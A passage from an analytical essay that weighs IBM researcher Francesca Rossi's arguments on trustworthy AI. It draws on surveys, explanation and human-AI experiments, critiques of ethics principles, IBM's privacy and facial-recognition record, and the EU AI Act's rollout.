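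Patients who distrust medical AI may have little chance to refuse it, because whether a hospital adopts a system depends mostly on its managers and clinicians. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue in *Before and beyond trust* that it is at best ineffective to base the relationship between people and medical AI on public trust. They prefer to speak of reliance.

IBM, whose earlier survey Rossi cited, published a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives in June 2026 (IBM, 2026). Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Only 11% of respondents felt completely prepared for the planned scale of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Frontier Enterprise's *CIOs, CTOs face growing AI control gap as enterprise deployment scales* reports that Oxford Economics helped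 run the survey in 33 countries and territories between January and April, and that 70% of the executives said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. In IBM's separately published results for the United Kingdom and Ireland, 83% said adoption was outpacing governance.

If these answers are accurate, many companies are adopting AI before they have the control that Rossi thought they would want, though IBM again has a commercial interest in the result. The results also raise a difficulty for Bryson, who wants people to answer for what AI systems do. An executive who cannot control a system, or does not know it exists, can do little to prevent damage it causes.

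Another IBM survey suggests that caution does slow some uses of AI. It covered 1,667 executives responsible for AI between April and June 2026, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). This is the best recent support for Rossi's prediction in business, but the delayed actions may still have gone ahead, and a legal department may hold up a system that everyone in the company trusts.

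### Whether explanations lead to well-placed trust

Rossi expects explanations to help people trust AI. Since she wants that trust to be at the correct level, explanations should help users accept good advice and reject bad advice. Several experiments have tested whether they do, and the results are mostly disappointing.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw predictions from an ordinary AI model for some cases, and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for others. Half of the clinicians also saw images that explained the predictions by marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model. Without AI,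 the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations should have helped the clinicians notice that something was wrong with the biased model, for instance when the marks fell on parts of the image unrelated to the lungs. The difference they made was so small that it may have been due to chance. The clinicians were answering an online survey and had no real patient to examine, so they may have been less careful than on a ward.

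Explanations can work better when they make the AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made the suggested route quick to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. On easy mazes, explanations made no clear difference. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

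The percentages in IBM's OpenScale do not make an answer easy to check in this way. An insurer's employee still has to investigate a claim to find out whether it is honest, so she may accept the model's answer without checking it.

In an older study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models, despite some understanding of the mathematics.

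These experiments used older systems. Current chatbots explain themselves in fluent sentences, which may be easier to question but can also be more persuasive.

### Whether people and AI do best together

Rossi also claims that businesses get the best results by combining AI with human abilities. To test this, researchers have to compare the combination with both people alone and AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) collected 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that made both comparisons.

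On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was small (0.23 standard deviations). It arose mainly in tasks where people made decisions, which are the tasks Rossi has in mind, while there were signs of gains in tasks where they created something. It also depended on whether people or AI were better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, because people too often overruled the AI when it was right. In another, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Those people were better at the task than the AI, and they seem to have known when it could help. Adding explanations made no significant difference to the overall result.

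AI has improved greatly since these experiments, so it now more often outperforms the people it works with. If the pattern still holds, Rossi's claim is now harder to defend for decisions.

A well-designed combination of people and AI can still improve on current practice in a high-stakes setting. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, which is the usual procedure. In the other, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

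With AI support, screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to ecancer (January 2026).

This is stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, because the women were real patients and the radiologists were doing their normal work. It supports Rossi's more modest claim that AI can help professionals do better. But the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it does not show whether radiologists using AI did better than the software would have done by itself.

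## Whether companies keep their own principles, and what law has added

Rossi wants people to trust the companies that make AI as well as the technology. The second objection to her essay is that a company's promises are weak grounds for trusting it. A company gains goodwill as soon as it publishes its principles, but it gives up nothing for them until one gets in the way of a sale. If it then breaks that principle, outsiders may never find out.

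### Why principles work better in medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, developed this objection in the most detail in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He counted at least 84 published sets of principles for AI. He began from the AI4People paper's finding that these sets closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. Those principles have influenced how doctors behave, but Mittelstadt argues that they needed support that AI development lacks.

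Doctors broadly share an aim with their patients, and professional codes and the law require them to promote the patient's interests. A software company's main duty is to its shareholders. If it sells a system to an insurer, the two companies and the customer making a claim may all want different things from it, and nobody is required to put the customer first.

Medicine also has a long history of failures that changed its rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and American research rules of the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines, often work in large teams and may never learn whom their decisions have harmed. Mittelstadt finds their professional associations' codes short, theoretical and lacking in practical advice.

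Hospitals have ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents to help them apply a principle to a particular case. AI companies have no methods as well tested, and their principles use words such as "fairness" that people can reasonably interpret in different ways. A company like the insurer in the earlier example can therefore keep a promise of fairness by choosing a test that its system passes.

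The last difference is enforcement. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patients can sue. Most countries let people write software without a licence, and the worst penalty a professional association can impose is expulsion. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis which found that professional codes affected unethical behaviour only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

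He adds that voluntary codes can do harm by giving policymakers a reason not to regulate. His proposals include binding accountability for organisations, research on real systems inside companies, and licences for developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with police facial recognition.

IBM is more like a manufacturer of drugs or scanners than a doctor. Such a manufacturer also has shareholders and owes patients no special loyalty. Patients can rely on its products largely because regulators check them and courts can award damages. This makes Mittelstadt's point about professional culture less important and his point about enforcement more important, because a law on products could work even if AI development never became a profession.

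Rossi's essay already concedes much of his case by calling principles a first step and asking for law, standards and incentives together. Luciano Floridi, the lead author of AI4People, soon made a similar concession. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) called the gap between principles and practice large. Principles can still be useful inside a company. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors test a system against the company's declared principles before release.

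Rossi and Mittelstadt differ more over tools. Mittelstadt warns against treating ethical disagreements as design flaws that engineers can fix, while most of the remedies Rossi describes in detail are software. He also wants to ask whether a company should build a given product at all, a question Rossi hardly discusses.

### Metzinger's charge of ethics washing

Rossi had a chance to influence policy through the High-Level Expert Group. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies, including IBM. The Commission presented the group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, two months after the journal put Rossi's essay online. The guidelines set seven requirements, none of them legally binding: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and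 fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, attacked the guidelines as soon as they appeared. In an article partly reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He dismissed the idea of trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense", for much the same reason as Ryan, and saw it as decoration for an investment strategy. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported his wider accusation that companies had created an industry of "ethics washing", encouraging ethical debate to delay binding rules.

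Metzinger's most specific complaint was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He had wanted the group to rule out autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. In slides for the European Parliament, he wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry dominated the guidelines (Metzinger, 2019). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on some unsuccessful proposals for the text, wrote the day after its release that he shared Metzinger's disappointment (Häggström, 2019).

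Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best in the world. The large share of members from companies supports his complaint about their influence but does not prove that they wanted to delay regulation. IBM's conduct is a more direct test of whether a company's principles have any effect.

### IBM's record

On 29 January 2019, eight days before Rossi's essay appeared online, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset describing about a million photographs of faces. IBM meant the dataset to make facial recognition fairer. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that IBM's software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong in 34.7% of cases, compared with 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. IBM took the pictures from a public collection of Flickr photos and added estimates of age and gender, and measurements such as the distances between facial features.

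NBC News reported in March 2019 that IBM had not asked the people in the pictures, or the photographers, for permission. IBM answered that it took privacy seriously, gave access only to verified researchers and let people opt out. But NBC found that opting out was almost impossible, because photographers had to send IBM links to the pictures they wanted removed and IBM had not published a list of those it had used.

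The photographers had chosen licences that allowed reuse, so IBM could say it had respected their rights as creators. But those licences did not show that the people photographed had consented. In 2020 two Illinois residents sued IBM under a state law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting measurements of a person's face, and a federal judge let the main claims go ahead that September. IBM had sacrificed privacy in pursuing fairness, and its principles did not establish which should come first.

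The other case concerned the Weather Channel app, which IBM had bought in 2016. In January 2019 the Los Angeles city attorney sued the IBM subsidiary that ran it. According to the suit, the app asked users for their location to give them local forecasts, but did not make clear that the company also used the data for advertising and shared it with other businesses. IBM said that the app had always been transparent and that the company would defend its disclosures vigorously. The parties settled in August 2020, and the company agreed to tell users more clearly what it did with their location data.

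The settlement does not establish that IBM broke the law. But Rossi had listed transparent data policies among IBM's principles, and the company improved the app's notice only after a government lawyer sued. The app, which IBM sold in early 2024, earned money from advertising, unlike most of IBM's business.

In IBM's favour, its AI Ethics Board, now the Responsible Technology Board, reviews the company's uses of AI. Rossi told Techopedia that this governance is centralised across IBM. Such a board could provide some of the enforcement that Mittelstadt finds missing, but its members work for IBM, and a customer harmed by an IBM system cannot appeal to it.

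In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. The commitment was real, but CNBC reported that the business had brought in little revenue.

The word "general-purpose" in IBM's 2020 letter turned out to be an important qualification. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometrics system that would include matching photographs of faces. IBM replied that police and immigration services would use the system to identify suspects from a database, and that it could not search for faces in a crowd. The contract may be consistent with the letter's wording, but many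 people who read about the withdrawal would not have expected it.

### Whether other companies disclose as much

IBM's best result is in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities publish. It covers developers of foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots and many other products. The researchers check 100 items of information, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power the developer used and what it knows about the model's risks. The developer gets a point for each item it discloses well enough. The scores for December 2025 were:

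| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

IBM had scored 64 in May 2024. The average for all companies fell from 58 to 41 between the two editions, partly because the researchers changed the items and the list of companies. A high score means a company has disclosed a lot about its model, but the model can still be biased or unreliable.

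The index shows that companies can meet Rossi's demand for openness and stay in business, but that few do so voluntarily. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and technical staff may insist on knowing what they are buying. This supports Rossi's view that trust matters commercially in enterprise AI, but gives little hope that market pressure alone will make the companies with the most widely used chatbots more open.

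### From guidelines to the AI Act

In January 2020 IBM called for "precision regulation", with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. It wanted companies to appoint an official responsible for AI ethics, tell people when they are dealing with AI, explain its decisions and test it for bias. In *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security*, Montgomery and Rossi (2023) repeated that governments should regulate uses of AI and avoid broad rules for the technology itself. This would shift some of the burden from the company that built a model to the organization that uses it, such as a hospital or insurer.

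The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 disappointed many in the expert group, according to two of the group's ethicists in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background). But the Commission proposed a binding law in 2021. When the European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024, IBM (2024) welcomed it and predicted, much as Rossi would have, that it would encourage trust in AI.

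The Act partly follows IBM's approach, because its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. But it also regulates general-purpose models directly, which IBM's approach would have avoided. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training data, one of the subjects on which companies were most secretive, according to the index.

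The Act also brought back some of Metzinger's red lines. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring and the building of facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet. The second ban covers something close to what IBM did in 2019, although the Act exempts scientific research. The Act does not cover military uses, so it does not ban autonomous weapons. The guidelines did not prevent binding rules in Europe, if companies had hoped they would.

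Rossi's proposals from AI4People have had mixed results:

| Proposal | What the EU has adopted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Checks on high-risk systems before sale | Delayed until December 2027 for most uses |
| Explanations | A right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions | Depends on the delayed high-risk rules |
| Redress | Complaints to national authorities; compensation for some harm from defective software | Compensation rules start on 9 December |
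| Metrics | Technical standards to support the Act | Unfinished |
| Oversight agency | An AI Office within the Commission, alongside national authorities | Working since 2024; power to penalise developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay because the standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed that the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Even then, most companies with systems in the first group will check their own compliance. This is much weaker than an independent audit, and it leaves room for the selective testing that worried Arnold and colleagues when they designed factsheets.

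The law has made the least progress on redress. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people to prove in court that an AI system had harmed them. It dropped the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised law on defective products does cover software, including AI, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program may therefore have a claim under it against the manufacturer, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a biased program does not.

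The insurer in Rossi's example could probably also use its fraud detection system without meeting the high-risk duties. The high-risk list covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but it does not mention systems that look for fraud in claims. The insurer's customers would have to rely mainly on older laws, such as the EU's data protection law of 2018, which in many cases lets people contest a fully automated decision and ask for a human to review it.

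### Slowing AI down or governing it faster

These delays bear on a disagreement from late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

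Rossi argued against a slowdown at an event in Italy on 26 November. "Stopping or slowing a global process is impossible," she said in Italian, as Pulcini (2026) reported for the news agency Adnkronos. In the fuller account in Zazoom's *Rossi Ibm* (2026), she added that slowing new capabilities treats them as separate from the governance of the technology. She wants the two to develop together. In 2023, she and Montgomery had similarly opposed a pause in AI development.

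Rossi's word "impossible" is too strong if it applies to every kind of slowdown. A company can delay its own models, and a government can delay those of companies under its laws. Her claim is easier to defend if she means that no single country can slow AI development worldwide, since developers elsewhere could carry on.

Both speakers have commercial interests. IBM sells software for governing AI and does not compete to build the most powerful models. Anthropic does, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for slower development. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this by giving the government power to block training, but a company that is ahead may still gain from rules that slow everyone.

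Rossi and Amodei both want governance to keep pace with what AI can do, but they differ over what should happen when it falls behind. If a company must finish a three-month safety check before going further, the check slows development. When the standards for its high-risk AI rules were late, the EU instead postponed companies' duties and let them keep selling the systems.
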